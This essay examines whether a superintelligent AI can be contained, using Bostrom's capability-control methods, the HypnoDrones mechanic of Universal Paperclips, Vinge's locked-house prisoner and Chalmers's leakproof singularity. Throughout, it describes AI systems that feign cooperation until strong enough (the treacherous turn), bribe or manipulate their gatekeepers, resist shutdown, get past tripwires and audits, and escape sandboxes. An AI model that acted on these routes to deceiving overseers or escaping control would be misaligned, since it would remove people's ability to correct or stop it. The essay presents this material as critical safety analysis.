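# The HypnoDrones Thought Experiment and Whether a Superhuman AI Can Be Contained

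## What containing an AI means

In *Universal Paperclips*, a 2017 browser game by Frank Lantz, the player is an AI that makes paperclips. The AI wins the trust of its human supervisors and then releases a swarm of drones called HypnoDrones. After that, no human can stop it, and it turns the Earth, and eventually the universe, into paperclips.

The scene dramatises the claim that people cannot contain an AI much smarter than they are once it is running. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about this claim for decades. Whether it is true depends largely on what "contain" and "much smarter" mean.

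### Containment and alignment

Containing an AI, or boxing it, means limiting what it can reach and affect, whatever its goals are. Aligning an AI means giving it goals that people would endorse, so that it does not aim to cause harm. A bank does both with its staff when it tries to hire honest people and also locks the vault.

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) describes two parts of containing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad abilities of a human mind. Developers have to stop the system from tampering with its surroundings and protect their ability to observe it accurately, so that a log file shows what the program actually computed. An AI that stays on its machine but can falsify its records has already got past part of its containment.

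According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a system perfectly aligned with its developer stays controllable, but an unaligned one might also stay under control, given sufficient safety measures. A footnote adds that whether any measures are sufficient depends on how capable the system is. Researchers dispute whether any are sufficient for highly capable systems, and this is the question at issue in the argument about containment.

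The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international panel of experts, uses "loss of control" for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, an AI would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and an environment that gives it the opportunity. Alignment addresses the propensity, while containment mostly limits the opportunity. An escape need not be disastrous if the AI's aims are good, so containment is useful mainly when alignment has failed or when nobody can tell whether it has. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and the report attributes this to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them.

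The AI in the old claim is usually a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all kinds of thinking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the term familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Such an AI is still hypothetical, so much of the evidence about containing one comes from analogies, proofs and weaker systems.

### Why an AI might push against its limits

Simple tools such as pocket calculators don't need containment. The worry about more capable systems rests largely on two theses that Bostrom (2012) presented together in *The Superintelligent Will*.

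The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals could be, a final goal being one that the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He gives deliberately silly examples, such as an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi forever. More intelligence would make the first AI better at counting sand, but would not necessarily make it recognize that the sand doesn't matter. Even if there are moral facts that any fully rational agent would understand and obey, an AI could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand them.

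The main doubt is that intelligence and values may not be so easy to separate. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden", with each organism learning what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems a stronger argument that a paperclip-minded superintelligence is unlikely than that one is impossible, and Bostrom claimed only that one is possible. A footnote in the 2012 paper warns that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence whatever goal one likes. That warning weakens the optimistic case as much as the pessimistic one, because a goal that respects human beings may also be hard to install.

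The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue the same intermediate goals, because those goals would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The plainest example is staying in existence. An agent that wants something to happen next year can usually do more about it if it is still running then, even if it doesn't fear death or value survival for its own sake. Another is protecting its final goals from change, since an AI that wants to make paperclips will make fewer if its keepers rewrite that goal. A third is gaining resources. Bostrom notes that even an AI with a modest goal can have a use for more of them. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

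This conflicts with containment measures. An off switch threatens the AI's continued running, and a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that should keep a program from affecting anything outside it, also keeps the program away from resources. Babcock and colleagues argue that an AI under test, if it knew its situation, would probably want to pass, even if the developers were testing for a property it lacked, and would want control of the test environment if it could get it. In their example, an AI learns to play Super Mario Brothers for the highest possible score. It exploits bugs in the game because they are as much a part of its world as running and jumping. If a flaw in the software underneath the game offers an even higher score, the AI has the same reason to exploit that. It doesn't need malice, or even a wish to be free, to behave this way. Developers therefore face a circular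 problem, because the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

The main doubt about instrumental convergence is that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a personal example. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but concern for other people and the rule of law makes a bank robbery unlikely, even one with no risk of capture. Thorstad also finds that the leading arguments, formal and informal, do not show that an agent that seeks some power would seek so much that humanity permanently loses its own.

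Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a formal model to defend part of the thesis. He argues that power helps with most possible goals, but that this fact may predict little, because one often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The fact predicts more when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This exception matters for containment because an AI that could defeat every human barrier is much closer to that position than one that could not.

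It takes less to threaten containment than to cause a catastrophe. A barrier is tested whenever an AI has a reason to get past it, and extra computing time or a better test score would be reason enough. Thorstad's objection is strong against the inference that humans will lose control because power is useful to an AI, but it doesn't rule out the smaller worry that an AI may sometimes try to get past a barrier.

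### Four kinds of capability control

Bostrom's 2014 book divides the ways of keeping a superintelligence safe into motivation selection and capability control. Motivation selection shapes what the AI wants, so it belongs with alignment. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and its main methods are boxing, incentives, stunting and tripwires. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, goes through these methods, as does John Danaher's fuller commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET).

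Boxing is containment in the sense above. It can be physical, with a sealed room and no robotic arms, or informational, with no internet connection and, at the extreme, a text terminal on which the AI may answer only yes or no. But an AI has to interact with someone to be useful, and a clever enough AI might fool that person.

Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperating is in its interest. The version that Danaher found most interesting uses reward tokens, secret strings of numbers that are the only thing the AI values. The keepers make them in advance, hand them over one at a time, and destroy them if the AI tries to seize them. The first token is worth 99% of all the satisfaction the AI can have, the second is worth 99% of what remains, and so on. Suppose that misbehaving carries at least a 2% risk of losing the next token, and cooperating less than 1%. By misbehaving,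 the AI would lose, on average, about 1% of everything still at stake. All the later tokens together are worth only 1% of that total, and a cooperative AI can expect to collect nearly all of their value anyway, so it could gain almost nothing from a long-term plot. The arithmetic works, but it assumes that the AI trusts the people who hold the tokens. Bostrom points out that an AI that feared their incapacity, or a change of regime, might take precautions that are dangerous to everyone else.

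Stunting means limiting the AI itself with slow hardware, little memory or a narrow range of data. The limits must be tight enough that the AI can't overcome them, but not so tight that it becomes an ordinary, dull program. It is also hard to tell how narrow the data really is, since an AI that sees only facts about peptide chemistry might still infer a surprising amount about the wider world.

Tripwires are checks that lead developers to shut the project down if the AI crosses a set limit. They can detect a jump in ability, a suspicious change in the AI's internal processing, or behaviour such as an attempt to communicate from inside the box. An advanced AI might find a way around them. Developers might also bypass them out of impatience with alarms that keep interrupting their work.

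Danaher stresses that any of these measures would have to be in place before the AI became superintelligent, since it might be too late afterwards. They may also only delay the danger. *Superintelligence 13* suggests that someone less careful could build an unrestrained AI while the careful group is still containing its own, but adds that this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained AI could be useful enough to help people reach a more stable situation.

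### Four barriers

In practice the arguments about containment concern four barriers, and each has its own way of failing.

- The machine's walls are the hardware and software between the program and everything else. They fail if the AI finds a flaw that its developers missed.
- The people who guard it are its gatekeepers, a gatekeeper being anyone with the power to release an AI or widen its access. Here the AI needs no flaw in the software. Persuasion or deceit would do.
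- The answers it may give are the barrier around an oracle, an AI whose keepers allow it only to answer questions. People act on answers, so this barrier fails if a harmful answer looks like a helpful one.
- The power to switch it off is what remains when the others have gone. An AI that reaches systems outside its sandbox while its developer can still shut it down has achieved a breakout. If it runs somewhere its developer can no longer shut it down, that is a full escape.

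The barriers depend on one another. A tripwire is of little use if nobody can act on the alarm, and perfect software does not help if a gatekeeper lets the AI out. So evidence against one barrier may be of little use in judging the others. For example, a person who persuades a gatekeeper to let the AI out has not tested the technical barriers.

### What "sufficiently capable" means

People who say that nobody can contain a sufficiently capable AI may mean either of two quite different things.

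The claim that a sufficiently capable AI cannot be contained is true by definition if "sufficiently capable" means "able to escape". In the same way, no lock keeps out a sufficiently skilled burglar if any burglar the lock stops is counted as not skilled enough. No experiment could support or refute such a claim, so it does not help a company decide whether to switch on a system it has just built.

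The other meaning is a level of ability defined without mentioning escape, such as the skill of the best human security researchers, or superintelligence as defined above. The claim is then an empirical one that could be false and needs evidence. The AI agents that escaped company sandboxes in 2026 provide evidence of this kind, but only about particular sandboxes and levels of skill.

The definition of superintelligence comes close to implying that such an AI could escape, because "nearly all kinds of thinking" presumably includes breaking into computers and persuading people. But even an AI far better than any human at finding flaws can escape only if there is a flaw to find, just as a chess program much stronger than any grandmaster cannot force a win from a position that contains none. Whether real machines, with real people around them, can ever be free of such flaws is a factual question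 that a definition cannot settle.

"Cannot contain" can also be meant in a stronger or weaker sense. The strongest claim is that nobody could ever contain such an AI under any conditions, and a single sealed computer that nobody consults might be enough to refute it. A weaker claim is that nobody can contain the AI reliably, and without unreasonable expense or effort, while using it. This could easily be true even if the strongest claim is false.

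Babcock and colleagues classify containment measures by how much of a burden they impose. A light measure burdens developers about as much as adopting a software library, a medium one noticeably slows the AI or the work on it, and a heavy one severely hinders either. An off switch within easy reach is a light measure. Restricting the AI to a few multiple-choice answers would deal with the danger of it talking its way out, but this is a heavy measure because it would also take away much of the reason for having the AI. When they wrote in 2016, existing research had concentrated on heavy measures, which came with theoretical guarantees but looked too burdensome for competing projects to adopt.

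How reliably a sandbox must work depends on whether its developers can recover from a failure. A sandbox that fails once in a thousand runs may be acceptable if they can shut the program down and try again. But if the program is an AI capable of full escape, they would have, on average, a thousand runs before losing it for good.

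## The HypnoDrones in Universal Paperclips

The HypnoDrones are an event in the computer game *Universal Paperclips*. No philosopher proposed them in a paper, and the argument they stand for has no standard version, so anyone who uses them as a thought experiment has to work from the game's rules. Those rules set out unusually precisely how an AI goes from asking permission for every new processor to not needing permission.

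### From the paperclip maximiser to the game

The game grew out of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, used it to illustrate an early form of the orthogonality thesis, which held that a superintelligence's only goal might be to serve humanity or to make paperclips. He also argued that the paperclip goal could come about by accident. A well-meaning team could make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the AI would turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom proposed giving a superintelligence philanthropic values. He doubted that confinement would work, since the AI might persuade its handlers to release it.

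Bostrom may not have been the first to choose paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute researcher and one of the best-known people warning about superintelligence, told Wired in October 2017 that the idea sounded like something either he or Bostrom would say. He thought it had probably started on a mailing list years before. In Yudkowsky's version, nobody has to want paperclips, because the developers lose control of the AI's goal as it improves. A tiny molecular shape that happens to look like a paperclip best satisfies the goal it ends up with.

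Frank Lantz, who directed New York University's game centre, had read Bostrom's 2014 book and spent time on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss such scenarios. He started the game to teach himself the programming language JavaScript and thought it would take a weekend, but it took nine months. Lantz announced it on 9 October 2017, and Wired reported that 450,000 people played it in the first 11 days, most of them to the end. *2017*, a history of the game from 50 Years of Text Games, puts the later total at two million.

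*Universal Paperclips* is a "clicker", a game in which the player clicks a button to make a number go up and then buys things that make it go up faster. Lantz told Wired that playing such a game shows people what it is like to be "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal". The orthogonality thesis says a highly intelligent AI could be in that position. The AI in Lantz's game has no bug in its goal system, since its keepers want paperclips and it makes them.

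Lantz also had the story's betrayal in mind from the beginning. In PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before*, he explained that the player would prove their loyalty to the human keepers through feats such as curing cancer and bringing about world peace, then "instantly throw all of it under the bus".

### How the AI earns its release

The AI's human supervisors control it by limiting its computing power. Processors determine how fast it can work, and memory determines how large a project it can take on. Each processor or unit of memory takes up one point of Trust, the game's measure of how far the supervisors let the AI expand. The system appears once the AI has made 2,000 paperclips, with the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled". The AI then has two points, already invested in one processor and one unit of memory.

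The AI gains some of its Trust by making paperclips. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, it gets a point at 3,000 paperclips, then at 5,000, 8,000, 13,000 and so on, following a Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. Including the two points the AI starts with, this brings Trust to 10 at 89,000 paperclips, 20 at 11 million and 30 at 1.3 billion. Each milestone is about 1.6 times the one before, so if production grows exponentially, the AI gains Trust at a steady rate.

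Public benefits bring in much more. The project list on the Universal Paperclips Wiki begins with six intellectual exercises worth one point each, including a limerick and two geometry problems. A project called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" adds another point and unlocks the four projects worth the most. World peace is worth 12 points, a solution to global warming 15, a cure for cancer 10 and a cure for male baldness 20. The AI also earns one point for taking over its biggest rival and another for completing its monopoly, for a total of 66 from projects.

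Meanwhile the AI is working on its marketing. A project called "Hypno Harmonics" uses "neuro-resonant frequencies" to influence customers, and uses up a point of Trust. It leads to the HypnoDrones, which are described in the game as "Autonomous aerial brand ambassadors" and which end the supervisors' control of the AI. Designing them takes 70,000 operations, which normally means 70 units of memory, although quantum computing can make up for some missing memory. On the route that the wiki recommends, the AI reaches 70 units by using the 15 points of Trust that its supervisors give it for solving global warming.

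Releasing the drones takes 100 Trust. At 85 Trust and 101 million paperclips, the AI can start buying the last few points with cash gifts to the supervisors. The first gift costs $500,000 and the price doubles each time, so *n* gifts cost $500,000 × (2ⁿ − 1) in total. The projects contribute a net 65 points, because Hypno Harmonics uses one up, and the other 35 have to come from milestones and gifts.

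| Paperclips made | Trust from milestones | Trust from projects, after Hypno Harmonics | Gifts needed | Total cost of gifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 121 million | 25 | 65 | 10 | $511.5 million |
| 196 million | 26 | 65 | 9 | $255.5 million |
| 1.3 billion | 30 | 65 | 5 | $15.5 million |
| 14.9 billion | 35 | 65 | 0 | none |

An AI in a hurry has to spend about half a billion dollars on bribes for its supervisors. If it is willing to wait until it has made 14.9 billion paperclips, it only has to keep running the business well.

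When the AI releases the HypnoDrones, its Trust disappears and the second stage of the game begins, in which money has no use either. The AI can still add processors and memory, but now its own swarm of drones supplies them. 50 Years of Text Games prints the code that adds a processor. When a variable called "humanFlag" is zero, the code deducts the new processor from the drones' "swarm gifts".

### What good conduct is evidence of

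In this story, the gatekeepers are the barrier that fails. The AI gets every processor with permission and never breaks into anything. Its supervisors start with tight limits and relax them as the AI proves itself, much as a firm does with a new employee.

Rewarding good conduct with more freedom is reasonable when someone who would misuse more freedom is likely to misuse a little of it first. The policy fails when someone with bad aims is just as likely to do what earns the freedom. A cure for cancer is excellent evidence that an AI is good at medicine but hardly any evidence of its motives, because an AI that wanted ten more units of memory would produce the cure, and so would one that cared about patients.

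Suppose the supervisors think there is a 10% chance that their AI is hostile, and that a friendly AI would pass every test they can set. If a hostile AI would also pass every test, the chance that this one is hostile is still 10% after a thousand passes. If a hostile AI instead had an independent 1% chance of giving itself away in each test, it would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests, and a clean record would lower the supervisors' estimate from 10% to about 0.5%. The value of a clean record therefore depends on how well a hostile AI could hide, which the supervisors can't learn from the record itself.

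### The treacherous turn

Bostrom calls this danger the treacherous turn. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, leads up to it with a story in which AI systems gradually take over trains, cars and military vehicles. Some have accidents, such as a driverless truck that crashes into oncoming traffic, and investigators trace these to bad judgement by the AI. Smarter systems have fewer accidents, so people conclude that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is, and they have plenty of data to support this.

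Then a group of researchers tests a general AI in a sandbox. It behaves well, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. By now anyone who objects is in a weak position. Earlier alarms have proved false, the test results are excellent, whole industries and many scientific careers depend on the technology, and the researchers are close to something their field has wanted for decades. They let the AI out, and it destroys them, because the rule that smarter AIs are safer was true only of weak systems.

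In Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn, a weak AI cooperates, and increasingly so as it gets smarter. Once it is strong enough, it strikes "without warning or provocation" and starts to remake the world according to its own values. Its goal can stay the same throughout. Alignment Forum's *Treacherous Turn* explains the change by the AI's growing ability. Below a certain level, the AI gains more from trade and cooperation than from force, and it has reason to look friendly because its operators could shut it down or alter its goals. Above that level, it can take what it wants and resist being shut down. In the game, the HypnoDrones take the AI past that level in one step.

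Bostrom warns against considering only an AI that behaves well in order to survive. An AI might not mind being shut down if it expects its programmers to replace it with another that has similar goals. It might even deliberately malfunction in an especially reassuring way, so that the engineers who examine the failure draw the wrong lesson and trust the next system more.

A turn can also happen without any early deception. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For a long time it does this by giving helpful answers, having a delightful personality and making plenty of money. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is already too strong to stop, it goes ahead, and if not, it may hide the idea until it is. Before the AI had the idea, even a perfect lie detector would have found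 no deception. The HypnoDrones similarly start out as a way to sell more paperclips and end up acting directly on people's minds.

On the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), John Danaher discusses the treacherous turn as a reply to the objection that developers could test an AI thoroughly in a safe environment before releasing it. Bostrom answers that behaving well in the box is useful to friendly and unfriendly AIs alike. Danaher finds this plausible but thinks it has a serious drawback. If no amount of good behaviour can rule out a treacherous turn, people may already have built a dangerous AI that is hiding its abilities. He expects Bostrom would agree that a great deal of reassuring evidence should lower the estimated risk, but notes that Bostrom doesn't say so in the chapter.

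Danaher's worry is a good one, and the arithmetic above partly answers it. Good behaviour is evidence about any AI that would sometimes slip up. A hostile AI would also probably not become a perfect liar overnight. If it has something to hide and at first hides it badly, its developers get a warning. Bostrom's story works only if that period is very short or the developers miss the warning. But the objection about testing has little force for an AI that is good at deception and knows when it is being tested. Developers would then need other evidence, perhaps about what is going on inside the AI.

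### Waiting until it is ready

Lantz sent Yudkowsky an early version of the game, and Yudkowsky told Wired he lost some hours to it. He thought it took some narrative licence but got the essentials of AI right. The AI is strategic, he said, "building hypnodrones, but not releasing them before it's ready". He also said the AI is too smart to get into a long fight with the humans: "You just win." He thought anyone with no ethics who was paid to make as many paperclips as possible would do the same.

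This is a convincing description of what a clever and ruthless AI would try to do, but it isn't evidence that the plan would succeed. The player waits because the rules don't allow the drones to be released until the AI has 100 Trust, and there is no long fight because Lantz wrote the game so that the release always works. A real AI would have to judge when it was strong enough without knowing everything people could do to stop it, and it might get this wrong. It would also have a reason not to wait too long, since its keepers could replace it in the meantime. If it moved too early, it would give them a warning, which the supervisors in the game never get.

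Wired's reporter, Adam Rogers, spent his resources badly and could not get enough memory for the HypnoDrones, so he was stuck making paperclips for hours. Lantz, who blamed the game's design, told him to change the program to give himself more memory. Rogers did so and then destroyed the world in the game.

The supervisors' system works only if the AI cannot edit the limit on its memory. The story depends on this assumption, and its AI never tries to edit the limit. Babcock and colleagues' example of an AI that exploits flaws in the software underneath its video game suggests that developers shouldn't assume the same. *Universal Paperclips* is therefore a story about supervisors, and has little bearing on whether technical barriers could contain an AI.

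### What the ending depends on

The story contains two separate claims: that an AI can earn its release through good conduct and then betray the people who trusted it, and that nobody can stop it afterwards. Together, they assume that the keepers never audit the AI, its goal is fixed, it has no rival AIs, and it has a device that overrides human will in a single action.

The betrayal works mostly because nobody audits the AI. Trust in the game falls only when the AI spends it, never because the supervisors withdraw it. They could have become suspicious without reading the AI's mind, since it was researching how to influence people with special frequencies and designing a fleet of drones to go with them. The gifts of money should have worried them most. A friendly AI would also cure cancer, but it would have much less reason to give its supervisors $128 million, and another $256 million if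 that wasn't enough.

Supervisors like these are not hard to imagine. *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips*, a *New Yorker* article that Jayson_Virissimo shared on LessWrong in 2019, quotes Alberto Roldán, a film-maker who was adapting the game. He compared the keepers to "hyper-rich tech titans" with little interest in questioning what has made them rich. Better supervisors are possible, so people could do something about this assumption. An audit that only checked the AI's conduct would be little help against Bostrom's AI, which would behave well for the auditors too. The patient AI, which makes 14.9 billion paperclips, gives no gifts that auditors could question.

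Neither claim requires the AI's goal to stay fixed. An AI whose goals changed over time could earn its keepers' trust sincerely and misuse it later. The story is simpler if the AI protects its goal from change, as Bostrom would expect, but the claims require only that the AI wants something people would want to prevent when it gets its chance.

Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*, a sceptical essay about the game, asks how likely it is that such a sophisticated AI would still be unable to interpret its creators' intentions. Lantz's AI seems to interpret them very well. The project that unlocks the cures and world peace is called "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky's name for what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The AI works out what people want in order to get more Trust from them. The essay's doubt does little to weaken the story, because an AI can understand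 what people want without wanting the same thing.

The claim that nobody can stop the AI depends more on whether it has rivals. In the game its only competitors are companies, and it buys them. Another AI of similar ability might warn people or defend them, though it might also join the first AI. Danaher's reconstruction of Bostrom's wider argument includes a separate premise that the first superintelligence could gain a decisive advantage over every other intelligence because it was first. The Rhizome essay considers such a world a remote possibility, and suggests that a clever AI would keep humanity as a resource. That would be better than extinction, but the AI would still not be contained.

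The unstoppable ending depends above all on the drones. As the Rhizome essay points out, players never learn how the drones work, only that they put the whole world under the AI's control. Bostrom's 2003 paper lists "fine-grained control of human mood, emotion, and motivation" among the technologies that a superintelligence would be likely to develop, but it doesn't explain how such control would work or how many people it could reach. Persuasion of the kind that researchers have measured in AI systems changes only some people's minds. The drones have to work on almost everyone at almost the same time. If they failed on one person in a hundred, about 80 million people would be free to resist. If they took months, somebody could notice and turn the AI off.

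Without the drones, an AI with 100 Trust would be rich, powerful and very popular, but people could still shut it down. It would therefore have a strong incentive to influence whoever controlled the switch. It might do this well enough never to need the drones, since few people would want to switch off a machine that had cured cancer and ended war. Bostrom's definition of the treacherous turn doesn't require mind control either, only an AI strong enough for human opposition to fail. Lantz could give the AI that strength through a rule in the game, but anyone making this case about a real AI would have to explain where the strength would come from and how the AI could acquire it while people were still in charge.

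### The AI and its own probes

Once the AI has used up the Earth, it sends self-replicating probes into space, and the player takes over the supervisors' job. The probes have their own Trust score. More Trust makes them better at things like exploring, copying themselves and surviving hazards, but also raises the risk of "value drift", in which probes turn against the AI and abandon its goal. A screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games shows 77.6 octillion descendants of the original probes, of which the AI has lost 5.9 octillion, or about 8%, to value drift. These "Drifters" start a war for the matter in the universe. Wired's article notes that they rebel against the AI just as it rebelled against its human masters.

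So the superintelligence, which people could not contain, cannot contain its own machines either. Like the supervisors, it accepts the risk because more independence brings faster growth. Value drift is a rule of the game, not evidence that real AI systems would have this trouble. But it illustrates that an AI far more intelligent than humans may still be unable to control machines that are also far more intelligent than humans, because control depends on the difference in ability between the controller and the machines.

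The AI wins the war and makes paperclips out of nearly everything. The Emperor of Drift then tells it, "Everything We Are Was In You", and offers it exile in a new universe. If the player refuses, the AI eliminates value drift permanently. It then takes apart its remaining probes, drones and factories, and finally its own processors and memory, to recover the last of the wire.

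## Vinge's locked house and other analogies

The AI in *Universal Paperclips* is unstoppable because of a rule Lantz wrote. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave a reason to think a real AI would be unstoppable too. He argued that an AI as clever as its keepers, but much faster at thinking, would find a way to talk its way out. Much of the argument since then has also relied on comparisons, with prisoners, simulated civilisations, cats and emus.

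### A prisoner with time to think

Vinge wrote his paper for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Eric Drexler, best known for his writing on nanotechnology, also thought such machines were coming, but he believed people could confine them, physically or with built-in rules, and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical".

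Vinge asked the reader to imagine being confined to a house with only limited data access to the masters outside, who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. He had "little doubt" that within a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

A million minutes is about 1.9 years, so the prisoner has that long to think for every minute that passes for the masters. A master who goes to lunch for an hour comes back to someone who has had 114 years to work on the next sentence. The masters have to judge that sentence at their usual speed. They would be safe if they never listened, but they keep the prisoner for advice, which is why Vinge's word "impractical" is well chosen.

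Vinge thought that any built-in rules strict enough to keep a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

The same ratio also works against the prisoner, who has more time to think about each piece of information but doesn't get any more information. A master who talks at 150 words a minute delivers one word every four or five days of the prisoner's time. The prisoner waits 2,700 years for an experiment that takes a day outside, and 19,000 years if the masters need a week to follow the helpful advice. Vinge guessed that such a mind would probably "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time.

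Vinge also doubted that speed was the most important thing. He called fast thinking "weak superhumanity" and contrasted it with a "strong" kind, which would be better than a human mind in some way that is hard to describe. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked whether a thousand years of living as a dog would add up to any human insight. The locked house is persuasive partly because readers imagine themselves as the prisoner, and they already understand houses, masters and advice. A dog thinking at the same speed probably wouldn't escape from the house.

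### Learning a world from a few pictures

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) is a short story about prisoners with much more time and much less information. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One day the stars start to change in brightness, one each second, in a pattern that lines up only when seen from Earth. The changes stop after about a month and a half, when people have received 4,194,304 bits.

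The bits form a grid, and researchers study it for ten years before a second one arrives. By then they have two leading theories, and the second grid fits the theory that the grids are pictures of objects in five-dimensional space. The third shows how those objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expect. Thousands of years later, people can make out creatures with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock". They are fairly sure that the creatures are not very intelligent and that their own universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer.

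Humanity decides to get out by manipulating the aliens rather than looking for bugs in the simulation, because it might shut itself down by accident. It pretends to be stupid, studies the aliens' psychology and persuades them to give it internet access. Then it breaks into their computers and tricks one of the aliens into making the first of a series of tiny machines. All this takes three days for the aliens, who never suspect anything, and half a billion years for the humans, about 60 billion times as long.

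Yudkowsky wrote both the prisoners and the guards, so the plan's success is no better evidence than the HypnoDrones' success. But the story also contains a checkable claim about data. Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be seriously considering general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

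A computational physicist who blogs as titotal replied in 2023 that the pictures don't contain the necessary evidence. Two apples falling side by side attract each other, but a gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. The apples therefore appear to accelerate only downwards, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball, a special balance and a cage to keep out the wind to measure that sort of force. More footage wouldn't help much, because frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000. titotal illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and some grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics made with software that contained no law of gravitation.

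titotal was attacking a somewhat stronger claim than the one in the story, since an AI can have a theory on its list without having good grounds for it. For an escape, though, the grounds matter. An AI that has thought of a thousand possible designs for its box still has to find out which one it is in.

The two writers are closer on the underlying theory than they sound. Yudkowsky argues that one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, so four million bits could in principle single out one possibility among 2 to the power of four million. He adds that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. For example, an AI could not work out the night guard's name by thinking about a falling apple, however long it thought. What a confined AI's data are about therefore matters more than how much data it has.

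Even in the story, the humans need more than intelligence to escape. They work out much of the aliens' physics and psychology, then wait a million years until the aliens tell them how to signal back.

### Options nobody can list

Yudkowsky thinks that more careful guards would also fail, because they could not foresee everything a smarter prisoner might try. He named this problem in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015). An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable in this sense for a novice, but only within the game, because the novice knows it won't tip the board over.

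In the strong version, the agent uses facts that the observers don't know, so they wouldn't recognise a winning plan even if they saw it in advance. Someone in the 11th century could understand cooling a house by running river water over nearby surfaces, but wouldn't understand a sketch of an air conditioner. Yudkowsky applied this to gatekeepers in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"*, a podcast that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in 2018. He argued that the brain is a complicated system that nobody understands well, so a superintelligence might influence it by means that look like magic. He called the idea that human minds are secure "loony", and cited his own role-played tests of a gatekeeper as an illustration.

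The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy counts the same idea among the impossibility results in AI safety, under the name "unpredictability". That name is less misleading than "uncontainable", because the definition concerns what people can predict, not whether a wall would hold the agent. People can sometimes rule out an outcome without being able to list the agent's plans. For example, a perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a human who knows the basic strategies. The reference site Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes a similar allowance for any domain that is simple and closed enough, and *Strong uncontainability* accepts that no agent can be strongly uncontainable in every domain.

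If every possible escape requires a signal to leave the building, a guard can stop the signals without having to imagine the escapes. Yudkowsky grants that fundamental physics can rule some things out, if people have the physics right. But he points out that every game and every computer is part of the real world, which is much more complicated than noughts and crosses. The guard has to be sure that nothing besides those signals could carry a message out, including the staff who go home in the evening. Checking that is still easier than deciding whether a superintelligence's proposal contains a trick.

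In the air conditioner analogy, knowledge that the locals lack is a large advantage, but it isn't enough to build the machine. A modern engineer who arrived in the 11th century would know exactly how to build an air conditioner but would have no compressor, refrigerant or electricity. The engineer would need the locals' help for a very long time to make one that worked.

### The leakproof singularity

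In *The singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) described a "leakproof" version of what Vinge called the singularity, the runaway change that would follow the creation of superhuman intelligence. In this version, people build AI systems inside a simulated world that nothing can leave. The systems could even design more intelligent successors there, while their makers watched and decided whether it was safe to let any of them out.

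Chalmers concluded that this was "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI has to affect people to be useful or interesting to them, and merely observing the simulated world lets information out. If the AI can talk to its makers, it can tell them about the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save. If it can't talk but has read human texts, it can model human psychology and behave in whatever way would make the observers release it.

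So the makers also have to stop information from getting in, which is harder than it sounds because they designed the virtual world. It may have quirks that they never noticed but a superintelligence would. Even without clues, the superintelligence might plan for the possibility that somebody had designed its world. Chalmers thought that a superintelligence that wanted to leave a virtual world would almost certainly succeed.

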